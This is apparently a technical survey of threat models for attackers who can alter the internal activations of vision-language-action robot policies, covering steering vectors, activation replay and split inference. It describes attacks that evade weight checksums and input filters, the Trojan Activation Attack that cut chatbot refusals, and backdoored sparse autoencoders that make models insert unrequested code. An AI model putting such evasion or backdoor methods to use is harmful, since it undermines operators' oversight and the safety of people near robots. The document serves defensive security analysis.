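# Threat models for adversaries who can alter a robot policy's activations

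## How a robot policy runs and where its activations are

A robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into robot motion. As it runs, it computes millions of intermediate values, called activations, which last a fraction of a second before the next set replaces them. Someone with activation write access, the ability to change those values during a run, can change what the robot does without changing the image, the instruction or the model file. How much this matters depends on who could get such access and what else is between the network and the motors.

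Much recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are robot policies built on a model pretrained on images and text. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) puts the turning point in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a large multimodal model that outputs robot actions directly. VLAs have since reached paying customers. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Warsaw firm's claims that it runs a VLA in live warehouses and that its robots now stall and need human help about half as often.

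### The warehouse arm

For example, a warehouse robot arm might stand beside a conveyor, with one camera overhead and another on its wrist, and move items from bins into cartons. The warehouse software gives it an instruction such as "put the blue box in the carton". The policy runs on a policy server, a separate machine in the same building with a graphics processor (GPU). The arm's own computer sends images and joint readings to the server over a cable, and the server returns motions.

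This arm is invented, but real policies are run this way. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) ran its policies on one consumer GPU in a workstation in the same building as the robots, over a wired network. *Analysis of Multi-Client Inference Techniques for Vision-Language-Action Models* (de Lasa, Mofayezi and colleagues, 2026) considers warehouses and factories the most likely places for a fleet of robots to share an on-premises server. The reason is economic. A GPU serving one robot is idle more than 80% of the time, while the robot carries out its last set of motions, and could serve roughly five to ten robots if they took turns. This matters for the warehouse's security because one server may run the policies of several arms.

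### One control cycle

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow a full cycle. The inputs are up to four camera images, the robot's joint positions and a text prompt. A vision encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector called a token. The words of the prompt also become tokens. All of these go into the backbone, a 4-billion-parameter model that began as a general vision-language model. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the action expert, takes in the backbone's activations and outputs the next 50 actions.

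Those 50 actions are an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the policy outputs at once. Each action is a set of target positions for the joints or the gripper. A PD controller, a short formula rather than a neural network, then drives each joint toward its target based on the remaining error and how fast it is changing.

The robot usually executes only part of each chunk before switching to a newer one, and the number of actions it executes is called the execution horizon. In a small example from *VLALagBench* (2026), the policy predicts ten actions and the robot executes five. For π0.7, the horizon is 15 or 25 actions out of 50. Most robots in the π0.7 experiments carry out 50 actions a second, so 25 actions take half a second. The heavier UR5e arms carry out 20 a second, so 25 actions take 1.25 seconds. New camera images don't affect the motion until the next chunk arrives,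 so a single pass through the network matters more for a robot than a single word does for a chatbot.

On fixed robots, Black and colleagues measured about 109 milliseconds between requesting a chunk and receiving it, of which the neural network's computation took 97 and the cable connection 7. At 50 actions a second, that is long enough for more than five actions. A robot that waited for each chunk would pause visibly, so their method computes the next chunk while the arm is still moving. It holds fixed the actions that the arm will have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready and fits the rest to them. Each chunk therefore affects the beginning of the next. Apart from this overlap, and any past camera frames that the policy takes as input, each call computes its activations afresh.

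Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, divide a call into seven stages:

1. preparing the images on the ordinary processor
2. copying them to the GPU
3. vision encoding
4. the backbone's pass over all the tokens, known as prefill
5. action generation
6. converting the output into robot commands
7. a remainder for software overhead between the other stages

The activations arise in stages three to five. Earlier stages contain only images and text, and later stages contain only actions, so tampering with an image or a command is a different kind of attack from altering activations, even when the same server runs every stage.

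### Weights, activations and stored attention values

The weights of a network are the numbers it learned in training. They are stored in a file, which the server loads into GPU memory at start-up, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes when it applies those weights to a particular input. A checksum of the weights file covers only the weights, so it can't detect changes to the activations.

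Nearly all VLAs are transformers, stacks of similar layers that each add something to a running vector. If *h* is the vector for one token as it enters a layer and *f* is the layer's computation, the vector that leaves is

*h*′ = *h* + *f*(*h*).

This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds to it rather than replacing it, so what an early layer adds can survive to the end, and a change to the stream at one point also changes the input of every later layer. For π0, an earlier model in the same series, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) counts 256 tokens for each of three cameras and 32 for the instruction, or 800 in all. The backbone has 18 layers and its vectors are 2,048 numbers long, so one look at the scene produces about 1.6 million residual-stream values after every layer.

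Researchers can read and alter these values without changing the weights. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this in the action experts of frozen policies to make robots succeed more often. Its method is one of several forms of steering. The simplest form adds a fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the activations.

Attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, produces a second store of activations. For each token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, and the closer the match, the more of the other token's value it mixes in. The keys and values for the images and the instruction do not change within a call, so the software keeps them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. The first model's own documentation, *π0* (2024),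 describes ten rounds of action generation that reuse the same stored keys and values. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that on one consumer GPU the backbone pass takes 85 milliseconds and runs once per call, while ten rounds in the action expert take 163 milliseconds in total. Without the cache, the 85-millisecond backbone pass would have to run again in every round.

Models differ in how much of the backbone's state they pass to the action expert. In the comparison by de Lasa and colleagues, π0.5 passes the full key-value cache, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 passes a single embedding, and the VLA-Adapter model connects the backbone to the action expert at every layer. A finding about activations in one of these designs may not apply to another.

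### Two ways of producing actions

The older method treats actions as a kind of text. The software divides the range of each joint movement into bins and gives every bin a token, and the network outputs one token after another, as a chatbot does. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this approach can reuse all the existing software for serving language models, but that the delay grows with the number of values in an action. A chunk of 50 actions for two arms with 14 joint values between them needs 700 tokens in sequence. On a Jetson AGX Thor, a computer meant for use aboard robots, Xu and colleagues timed one such model, VLA-0, at 6.3 seconds a call, 99% of which went to generating 208 tokens. Some newer models instead predict all the action values in one pass.

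The other method begins with random noise. The action expert starts from a chunk full of random numbers and improves all 50 actions together over a few steps. In flow matching, the commonest version, the network outputs a velocity *v* that indicates which way to move the numbers, and each of *n* steps follows it a little:

*A*(next) = *A* + (1/*n*) · *v*(*A*, *o*, *τ*),

where *A* is the unfinished chunk, *o* the observation and *τ* the progress so far, from 0 to 1. π0.7 takes five such steps. Of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested, ten use flow matching, and the fastest of those needed 77 milliseconds on the same Jetson.

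Token models and flow-matching models differ in which networks produce activations and how often. A token model runs its large network again for every token, and each run adds to the cache. A flow-matching model runs the backbone once and the small expert several times over the same chunk. Its output also depends on random starting noise, so two untampered runs on the same image give somewhat different motions unless the operator fixes the noise. Anyone verifying a policy by repeating its computation has to record that noise too.

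### On the robot, on a server, or split

Running the policy on the robot keeps images, activations and actions on one machine. *Habilis-β* (2026) argues for this because the robot then depends less on the network and remote services, though its computing power and electricity are tightly limited. Xu and colleagues give privacy as another reason, since some camera images must not leave the site.

A robot policy usually runs faster on a server than on the robot's own computer. Jiang and colleagues at NVIDIA used a performance model to estimate that, before any network delay, π0 would take 53 milliseconds to run on a Jetson Thor aboard the robot, 31 on a consumer GPU and 3 on a data-centre GPU. These estimates assume ideal software, and real systems run slower. With network delay included, even a consumer GPU reached over Wi-Fi was faster than the on-board computer. The on-board computer was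 faster only when the connection was very poor or the data centre was far away.

The robot's owner may not own the server. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service in which customers upload data, fine-tune a model on the company's machines and run it from the cloud. Most of the deployments shown there worked this way, some with connectivity problems. These customers don't directly control the computer that holds the activations. The owner of the warehouse arm does, at least formally, but so do the staff and contractors who maintain the server.

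A split arrangement puts the backbone on a server and the action expert on the robot, so the key-value cache has to cross the network on every call. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this takes 12 milliseconds over very fast Ethernet, 44 over the newest Wi-Fi and 258 over 5G. The transfer makes splitting slower than using a server alone in every case they tried, and often slower than using the robot alone, so they consider it unattractive in practice. Splitting is also the only one of these arrangements that routinely sends activations over a cable or a radio link. The warehouse arm's cable carries images one way and action chunks the other.

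### The software and machinery around the policy

A runtime is the software layer that executes the network's operations on the hardware. PyTorch, the usual choice in research, runs a model as an ordinary program, while NVIDIA's TensorRT first compiles it into an optimised engine. The choice of runtime can slightly change the output. In *From Pixels to Actions*, compiling the network and caching some of its inputs nearly halved the computing time and moved the predicted positions by at most 0.002 centimetres. That shift is harmless for the robot, but a comparison between two machines has to allow for small differences that tampering didn't cause.

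An adapter is a small file of extra weights that specialises a base model, for instance to handle one warehouse's cartons. The usual kind, LoRA, keeps a weight matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that a layer computes *Wx* + *BAx* instead of *Wx*. If *W* is 2,048 by 2,048 and the thin matrices have rank 4, LoRA adds about 16,000 numbers to the original 4.2 million. The operator can merge the adapter into the backbone's weights beforehand or keep it separate while the policy runs, which added about 10 milliseconds on a 451-millisecond call in *GenVLA* (2026). Either way, the adapter changes the activations on every call, so whoever wrote it can alter them without logging in to the server.

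Two other devices in the warehouse contain no neural network. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery, here the conveyor. A safety controller is a separate controller whose only task is to stop or restrict a machine when a limit is crossed, for example when a person steps into the arm's working area.

### What a threat model states

A threat model is a statement of what an adversary can reach, what they know and what they want, and of what the defender trusts. The defender trusts a component if they assume the adversary cannot alter it. Without a threat model, the claim that a robot is secure, or that an attack works, has no definite meaning.

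Surveys of robot security classify threats differently. Li and colleagues sort attacks by timing, separating those that corrupt the training data from those that manipulate images and instructions while the robot is running. An adversary with write access to activations also acts while the robot is running, but does not need to manipulate its inputs. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026), which covers robots that use a language model as planner, sorts adversaries by knowledge instead. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights, a grey-box attacker knows part of it, and a black-box attacker can only give it commands. The survey calls white-box attacks the most potent and the least practical, and typical of malicious insiders or a complete leak.

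That ranking fits activations badly because it treats knowledge of a model as access to it. A threat model should list the two separately. All 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested are open, so a stranger can download one and study every layer but still have no way into the warehouse. A technician with an administrator's account on the policy server may be able to replace the software that runs the policy while knowing nothing about transformers.

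In one possible threat model for the warehouse arm, the adversary is a contractor who can change the software on the policy server but cannot enter the arm's working area or reprogram any controller. They know which open model the operator started from, but not what data the operator used to fine-tune it. They want the arm to damage goods occasionally without anyone suspecting the server. The defender trusts the cameras, the arm's motor controller, the PLC and the safety controller, but not the server. If the contractor also maintains the safety controller, the defender can no longer trust it or any protection that relies on it.

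## What write access to activations means

Activation write access is the ability to change one or more of a network's intermediate values after the images and instruction enter it and before the actions leave it. The rest of the network then computes with the changed values. Write access includes changing the key-value cache, because later steps of the same call read from it. Someone who controls only what the camera sees can also change the activations, but only to values that some image would produce, so this does not count as write access.

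An attacker who can only read activations does not have write access to them. The white-box attacker defined in *When Alignment Fails* (2025) knows a VLA's weights and intermediate representations, but the definition does not include the ability to change those representations. The attacker in *FreezeVLA* (2025) knows every parameter of the policy and uses that knowledge to design images that make the robot stop moving, but can change only the image.

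### The steering formula

The simplest use of write access is to add a steering vector:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Here *h* is the vector of activations for one token as it leaves a layer, and *v* is the steering vector, a fixed list of numbers of the same length. The number *α* scales *v*, and a negative *α* reverses its direction. The next layer receives the result, *h*′. For example, if *h* is (2, 0, 1), *v* is (0, 1, 0) and *α* is 3, then *h*′ is (2, 3, 1).

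*From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the usual way to find the direction *v*, which is to run the model on examples that differ in one respect, such as truthful and deceptive prompts, average the activations for each kind, and subtract one average from the other. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves the vectors at whatever length the subtraction gives them. *α* alone therefore doesn't determine the strength of the push, since a large *α* with a short vector can have less effect on the activations than a small *α* with a long one.

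Because the residual stream carries the added vector onward, a single addition affects every later layer too.

An adversary with write access can do more than this formula describes, such as removing a direction from the activations or replacing a whole vector with another. Steering is the form of write access that researchers have studied most.

### Four other ways to change what a robot does

An adversary could also change the policy's inputs, change its weights, get the operator to load an adapter, or overwrite the actions after the network has computed them. Published threat models often grant one of these powers and rule out the rest. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) assumes an attacker who can intercept the camera data and substitute a slightly altered image, but cannot change the instruction or the parameters, or command the robot directly. *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026)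 assumes one who can flip a limited number of bits in a deployed model's parameters and put an object in front of the camera, but cannot retrain the model or touch the control software.

| Power | Privilege needed | Persistence | Trace left | Check that could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing inputs | Access to the scene, the instruction channel or the camera data | As long as the altered input keeps arriving | The altered image or instruction, if the operator logs inputs | Comparison between cameras, or of logged images with the real scene |
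| Changing weights | Permission to write to the model file, or a way to alter the loaded copy in memory | A changed file survives restarts; a changed copy lasts until the server reloads the model | A file that differs from the original, or a loaded copy that differs from the file | A checksum of the file, or of the loaded copy |
| Loading an adapter | The operator's trust, or permission to choose which adapter the server loads | As long as the operator uses the adapter | The adapter file | A list of approved adapters, and tests of the policy with the adapter loaded |
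| Writing to activations | Control of the software or hardware that runs the network, of a component inside it, or of a link that carries activations | One call, unless something repeats the change | None in the inputs or the base model's weights; possibly altered software or an extra component | A replay check, a monitor on the activations, or a check of all the software on the server |
| Overwriting actions | Control of the software after the network, or of the messages to the robot | One action chunk, unless something repeats the change | Executed actions that differ from what the network computed | A replay check, or a comparison of the network's output with the commands that reach the robot |

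Writing to activations can leave evidence. An adversary who wants a lasting effect has to make the change again on every call, which requires something to repeat it, such as an altered program, an extra component or tampered hardware. A checksum of the weights will not find any of these, but an inspection of everything installed on the server might find the program or the component. An adversary who alters a single call leaves less evidence, though the effect can slightly outlast that call. In the method of Black and colleagues, each chunk shapes the start of the next, so altering one also influences the one after it.

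A sixth power is close to write access but involves only text. Some policies write a short chain of reasoning before each set of actions and then condition the actions on it. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, consider an adversary with "write access to text, and nothing else", who controls the serving software and edits that chain. In ten simulated tabletop tasks, they left the operator's instruction intact but swapped the names of objects in the chain, and the policy's success rate fell by 20.8 percentage points. When the instruction was wrong, replacing the policy's own chain with a correct one recovered 47.8 points of lost success. The chain, like activations, is an intermediate result that the policy depends on. An operator who logs the chain could notice that it names the wrong object, but could not spot such a change by reading a vector of activations.

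### When a steering vector equals a changed weight

The boundary between changing activations and changing weights is less clean than the table suggests. Many layers multiply their input *x* by a weight matrix *W* and then add a bias *b*, a stored list of constants. Adding a steering vector to the result gives

(*Wx* + *b*) + *αv* = *Wx* + (*b* + *αv*).

Adding a steering vector to a layer's output while the network runs has the same effect as adding that vector to the layer's bias in advance. For example, suppose the product of the weights and input is 0.7, the stored bias is 0.1 and the steering vector adds 0.5. The result is 1.3, the same as if the bias had been edited to 0.6, so later layers receive the same value either way. *Why Steering Works* (2026) makes this point in general and treats steering as a special case of changing parameters while the model runs.

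*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) seems to contradict it, because it states that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights. The two are talking about different weights. A matrix alone cannot produce a constant, since its output shrinks to zero as its input does. Only a bias can add the same amount regardless of the input, and many recent language models, Gemma among them, leave biases out of most layers. In such a model, storing a steering vector means adding a parameter that the original file does not have. Removing a direction is different. If *d* is a direction of length 1, removing it from a layer's output *Wx* gives

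*Wx* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*Wx*) = (*W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*)*x*,

so an edited matrix does the job permanently, with no bias and no extra computation.

The equivalence with a bias also holds only for a constant push, because a bias acts on every token in every call. Someone who can write to activations can push on only some tokens or only at certain times, which a fixed bias cannot reproduce.

An adversary can apply a constant push in three ways, which differ in where the change is and what could reveal it. If the adversary edits the bias in the stored file, a checksum of the file exposes the edit. If they edit the copy in GPU memory, as the attacker of Zhao and colleagues does with parameters, the file still matches and only a check of the loaded weights would reveal the edit. If they add the vector during the computation, both the file and the loaded weights match their originals. The robot moves the same way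 in all three cases, so activation write access is distinguished by the access the adversary has and the evidence they leave, rather than by its effect. A monitor that watches only the robot's behaviour has the same chance of noticing each change.

### The Trojan Activation Attack

Wang and Shu (2023) described malicious steering of chatbots in *Trojan Activation Attack*, before it was used on robots. At the time, researchers mostly discussed steering as a way to study or improve models. Wang and Shu computed steering vectors by comparing a chatbot trained to behave well with a model that lacked this training, and added the vectors while the chatbot ran. This made Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of open models, less truthful and more likely to produce toxic text. The share of harmful requests they refused fell by an average of about 40 percentage points for Llama 2 and about 60 for Vicuna.

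Wang and Shu's attacker knows an open model completely but cannot afford to retrain it. The attacker adds vectors to the model's activations, then offers the altered model to the public through a website, an API or a model-sharing platform. Wang and Shu argued that defences that inspect prompts would miss the attack because it leaves the user's prompt unchanged. They suggested, but did not test, two countermeasures. One is to check that a deployed model comes with no additional files, and the other is to design models in which an added vector produces no meaningful output.

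This attacker supplies the entire service and could have edited the chatbot's replies directly. Wang and Shu's case for steering therefore rests on the fact that it requires few resources and leaves nothing odd in the prompt. It does not show that anyone can access only the activations, which a separate threat category for robots would require.

### Is this a separate threat for robots?

The argument for treating write access to activations as a separate threat has three parts: some people can reach a policy's activations without being able to send motor commands, altered activations can change the robot's motion, and the checks that operators are most likely to have, on files and inputs, miss the change. If all three are true, a warehouse could verify its model file and its cameras, secure the link to the motors, and still have a robot that an outsider can redirect.

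Several groups have steered robot policies by altering activations, so the claim that this can change motion is the least doubtful part of the threat model. While preparing their attack on weights, Zhao and colleagues also found that large enough changes to single activations made a VLA fail simulated tasks. Common defences such as a checksum on the weights or a filter on images or instructions would miss these changes. An operator can detect them by checking all the software on the server or repeating the computation elsewhere, though this takes extra resources.

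Most of the disagreement about these threat models is over what else the adversary can access. Whoever can change a policy's activations usually controls the server that runs it, and that server also converts the network's output into robot commands. The adversary can therefore rewrite the commands directly, which gives exact control over the motion and requires no steering vector or knowledge of the network's representations. Steering only influences the motion, so on this view activation write access gives the adversary a less precise way to do what they can already do.

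This objection holds for the warehouse arm. The contractor who can change the software on the policy server can alter the incoming images, the weights in memory, the activations and the outgoing chunks, all on one machine. A separate entry for activations therefore adds little to the warehouse's threat model. The threat model should assume that a compromised server can send the arm any command, and rely on whatever limits the arm's controllers and the safety controller enforce. Those limits apply equally whether a command came from an altered activation or someone typed it in. This arrangement is common, and many customers of cloud services have it too, with a provider's server instead of their own.

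The objection fails where the person who can change activations cannot directly change what is computed from them. The clearest example is split inference with only the action expert on the robot. The server sends activations and never handles an action, so its operator can alter what the action expert receives but cannot choose the motion directly. Anyone who can modify traffic on the link is in the same position, unless the robot verifies that the data arrived unchanged. This check doesn't help against the server's own operator, who would sign the altered values.

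Few robots are likely to work this way today. Jiang and colleagues found splitting slower than using a server alone in every case they tried. But their estimates are for π0, which has to send a full cache, and splitting would slow a design less if it passed less data between the two parts. Trinh and colleagues mention a design, Fast-in-Slow, in which a slow reasoning system passes internal features to a fast acting system. Whoever deploys such a policy decides whether its two halves run on one machine or two.

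Plug-ins with limited rights are the other exception. An experiment has tested this case, but only on language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers insert into a larger one to make its activations easier to interpret. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a short list of active features, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. The rebuilt vector replaces the original, so whoever supplies the autoencoder decides what the next layer receives. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can only publish an autoencoder file. The attacker cannot modify the language model or the victim's software, and has no access once the victim has installed the file.

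Ahlers and colleagues changed only the autoencoder's decoder, so any given activation still produces the same features, which are what a user would normally inspect. With the altered decoder, three language models added an unrequested but harmless line that prints a greeting to the programs they wrote, at high rates in many of the configurations tested. In a second version, the line was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a chosen cue. Several standard quality measures for autoencoders changed little. A checksum would not have exposed the problem, because the victim received the same file the attacker had published.

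Robot policies are beginning to include components that could play the same role. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on large pretrained models, describes PRoP, a method that adapts a robot to its user by transforming the policy's intermediate features, but only when the user supplies the right key. Some defences also write to activations. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists one that steers the internal states of a robot's language model toward safe behaviour, and another, SAFE-Dict, that uses a dictionary of learned concepts to intervene while a VLA runs. An operator who installs such a component from an outside supplier gives that supplier influence over the activations. If the component is only a file of numbers, the supplier gains influence over nothing else.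 If it is a program that runs alongside the policy with the same permissions, its author can probably change the robot's actions directly as well, and the objection applies again.

Write access to activations is therefore a separate threat in a minority of deployments. That minority would grow if split designs became faster or if operators started sharing steering and monitoring components as they now share adapters.

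### What published robot threat models cover

Robot-security surveys cover a policy's internal states but rarely consider an adversary who can write to them. Li and colleagues, in their survey of VLA safety, sort attacks on running robots into semantic jailbreaks, visual and cross-modal attacks, and attacks through the physical environment. An attacker who alters activations on a server fits none of these categories. Gong and colleagues include adapters and hidden representations in what they call the foundation model layer. Their four kinds of attack on that layer are tampering with training or fine-tuning, manipulation through language, manipulation through vision, and misalignment (a model pursuing goals its designers did not intend). They also record an attacker's access by how much of the system the attacker can see, so their coding cannot distinguish an attacker who can read activations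 from one who can write to them.

Liu and colleagues come closer. They classify each attack by the first boundary the adversary crosses, and one of their twelve attack surfaces covers reasoning, attention and hidden states. Of the 58 attacks they collected up to August 2026, 12 involve that surface. Most of the examples they discuss reach the internal states indirectly, through means such as a printed patch in the camera's view, corrupted training or edited reasoning text. They worry that the category could become an "unfalsifiable catch-all", because every attack on an input changes internal states to some extent. An intruder on an inference server would probably belong to a different surface, which covers networks, middleware and cloud services. Only 6 of the 58 attacks and 2 of the 61 defences they collected concern that surface.

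*Physical AI* (2026), a broader survey, notes that attacks during execution can compromise communication, timing, services or model updates without touching the training data. That description could include altered activations, though the survey doesn't name them. The nearest published threat model for a robot is still the one from Trinh and colleagues, in which an adversary inside the serving software changes an intermediate result. They measured what such access can do but left open whether anyone is likely to have it, which they describe as a question about deployments.

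## What steering has done to robots in published experiments

Researchers have steered robot policies mainly to learn how they work or to make them succeed more often. None of the experiments below involved an attacker, but they show how precisely someone can control a robot by altering its policy's activations, and how often doing so only makes the robot fail. Most of the experiments ran in simulation, many on LIBERO, a collection of tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer.

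### Changing speed and height

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) reported the first steering experiments on VLAs in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. Each neuron in the layers they studied adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. When they translated these vectors into the model's vocabulary, many still corresponded to concepts such as "slow" or "up", even though the policy had been trained to output only actions. They then overrode the activations of chosen groups of neurons while the policy ran.

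Häon and colleagues steered OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in simulation on ten long LIBERO tasks with ten runs each. The "fast" interventions produced on average 27.73% more arm displacement than the "slow" ones, and 148.54% more in the most extreme configuration. Both figures compare two interventions, so they don't show how far either moved the arm from its normal behaviour. All ten matched comparisons were statistically significant, but the effect sizes ranged from about zero to large. The researchers did not report whether the steered robot still completed its tasks.

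They also steered a real UR5 arm. They first fine-tuned its policy, π0-FAST, a relative of π0 that outputs action tokens, on demonstrations in which the arm carried a toy at different heights or speeds. The instructions did not distinguish high demonstrations from low ones. Over ten runs for each condition, the "low" intervention produced the lowest paths, while "high" resembled the unsteered baseline. The "slow" intervention had a clear effect on speed, and "fast" had almost none. The researchers suggest that the policy may already treat its normal motion as high and fast. Steering randomly chosen neurons changed little, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than the interventions.

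The speed result on the real arm is weaker evidence than the height result. In the height test, the arm carried out the steered actions. In the speed test, the researchers ran the steered and unsteered versions of the policy on the same camera images, executed only the unsteered actions, and compared how far each version's predicted actions would have moved the arm. This comparison is fair because every version reacts to the same scene, but it doesn't show how steering would affect speed over a whole task. If the arm had executed the steered actions, each slower movement would have changed the next camera image and so the next prediction, and the effect could have grown or faded.

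Häon and colleagues list further limits. A group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and a vector that means "up" in one model or task may behave differently in another. They tested the real arm only on pick-and-place tasks.

### Strong steering and task failure

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured task success, which the earlier work had left out. They applied the same kind of fixed steering to OpenVLA on four sets of simulated LIBERO tasks. Without steering, the policy succeeded in 71.37% of runs. Strong steering for height reduced this to 27.37%, and strong steering for speed reduced it to 1.8%. In one microwave task, the steered arm lifted a mug so high that it hit the top of the microwave.

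It is less clear that the strong steering produced the intended motion. With steering toward greater height, the arm's average height fell slightly in all four task sets. Babu and colleagues consider average height a poor measure because the arm has to spend much of each task near the table. They prefer a measure of how far and how long the arm stays above a threshold, which rose in two task sets and fell in the other two. With steering toward greater speed, average speed also rose in two sets and fell in two, although the fastest stretches of motion became faster in all four. Weaker steering for height left success close to normal and hardly changed the height.

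Their remedy was a feedback controller, which measures the arm's height or speed during the task and adjusts the steering accordingly. One version used a PID controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Another used a small network trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for both the desired motion and completing the task. With the trained controller, the success rate averaged 73.88% for height steering and 76.12% for speed steering, slightly above the unsteered policy. But the controller achieved this partly by steering very little. The arm's average speed stayed within 2% of normal in every LIBERO task set.

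The controller had more effect on a different set of simulated pick-and-place tasks, where it made the arm about 26% faster on average while the success rate rose from 40% to 48.9%. Strong fixed steering made the arm even faster, but the success rate fell to 14.9%. Strong fixed steering also cut the success rate of another model, X-VLA, from 59% to 25%, so the damage was not limited to OpenVLA.

Feedback has also worked on a real robot. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) trained a linear function to estimate a feature of the robot's behaviour from the policy's activations, such as the arm's displacement, the type of grasp or the object the robot picks up. Their controller changes the activations only when the estimate leaves a chosen range, and makes the smallest change that brings it back. With π0.5, in LIBERO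 and on DROID, a standard research platform with a robot arm, this kept behaviour within the chosen limits more often while the robot retained its task performance. The controller added about 1% to computing time, so a server could steer a policy this way without a noticeable delay.

### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, replaced some of a policy's activations instead of adding a steering vector to them. They recorded activations while the policy successfully carried out one task, then inserted them while the same policy was running in a different scene with a different instruction. They wanted to know whether the activations represent a task in general, such as picking up a cup, or a path to particular places on the table.

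To decide which task the robot was following, they compared its motion with the motion of each task. If *a* is the action under injection, *a*ₛ the action from the recorded source task and *a*ₜ the action for the task the robot was told to do, they computed

Δ = cos(*a*, *a*ₛ) − cos(*a*, *a*ₜ).

The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way, so a positive Δ means the motion is closer to the recorded task. For example, cosines of 0.9 and 0.2 give a Δ of 0.7, which means the motion is much closer to the recorded task.

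In simulation, π0.5 followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 episodes, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a much smaller model. GR00T's rate ranged from 85.6% to 33.3% depending on the task set, and fell to 6.7% when the researchers compared the arm's speed and direction instead of the actions. These rates exclude steps where Δ was close to zero. Such steps made up only 0.3% of the total for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so X-VLA's rate of 99.8% describes less than half of its behaviour.

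The injection cut success at the assigned task to between 0 and 5% in all five VLAs. It was much less consistent at making the robot do the other task, and did not do so reliably with SmolVLA or GR00T.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm, using two tasks: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When the arm was given the toy instruction and injected with a recording from the blocks task, it followed the recording in 26 of 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it did so in 18 of 26. It never followed the other task without injection, and did so once in 48 trials with a random change of the same size. The hardware evidence covers only one model and this pair of tasks. The researchers also handled the policy's random starting noise differently on the real arm than in simulation, so the real and simulated rates are not strictly comparable.

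The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position in the recording. In all 50 trials, the injected arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed on nothing. The uninjected policy went to the object's new position. The recording therefore encoded a path to fixed coordinates rather than a general goal. A replayed pick would often miss on the warehouse arm, because items lie in different places in every bin.

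Some of their other tests show how easily a change to activations can disable a policy by accident. They passed π0.5's activations through a sparse autoencoder, which an operator might install to monitor a policy. One version preserved more than 95% of the variation in the activations, but task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3% because it averaged away differences between the actions in a chunk. Other models tolerated the same averaging. Switching off any single layer reduced X-VLA's success to zero, while SmolVLA kept most of its performance on three of four task sets when they switched off a layer of its action expert.

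### Steering toward success

Two groups have used steering to make robots more successful. Both compare activations from successful and failed runs. COAST (Miao and colleagues) strengthens the directions typical of successful runs relative to those typical of failures instead of adding a vector, so the change depends on what the policy is already computing. *RoboIRS* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier to tell success from failure and uses the direction the classifier finds as a steering vector.

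| Work | Policy | Where | Success without steering | Success with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | π0.5 | Simulation, ten long LIBERO tasks | 43% | 80% |
| Miao and colleagues | π0.5 | Simulation, seven kitchen tasks | 40% | 56% |
| Miao and colleagues | GR00T N1.5 | Simulation, the same kitchen tasks | 59% | 75% |
| Miao and colleagues | Diffusion Policy, which is not a VLA | Simulation, the same kitchen tasks | 32% | 46% |
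| Lei and colleagues | π0.5 | Simulation, 15 LIBERO tasks with altered scenes | 44.4% | 66.2% |
| Lei and colleagues | Cosmos Policy, built on a video model | Simulation, eight such tasks | 35.4% | 55.4% |
| Lei and colleagues | π0.5 | Real robot, removing memory from a motherboard | 12 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Lei and colleagues | π0.5 | Real robot, unplugging a USB connector | 6 of 50 | 16 of 50 |

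Miao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real DROID arm, with 15 trials each of opening a drawer, closing a microwave and putting a toy duck in a cabinet. Steering raised average success by about 40 percentage points. They ran GR00T N1.5 on the real arm only without steering, so the evidence for steering GR00T comes from simulation.

The starting points in the table are deliberately low. Fully trained policies rarely fail ordinary LIBERO tasks, so Miao and colleagues used versions from early in fine-tuning that produced both successes and failures. Lei and colleagues used a fully trained policy but changed the background or moved the objects, and chose tasks on which it succeeded roughly 10 to 85% of the time. In both cases the policy could already do the task some of the time, and steering made it do so more often.

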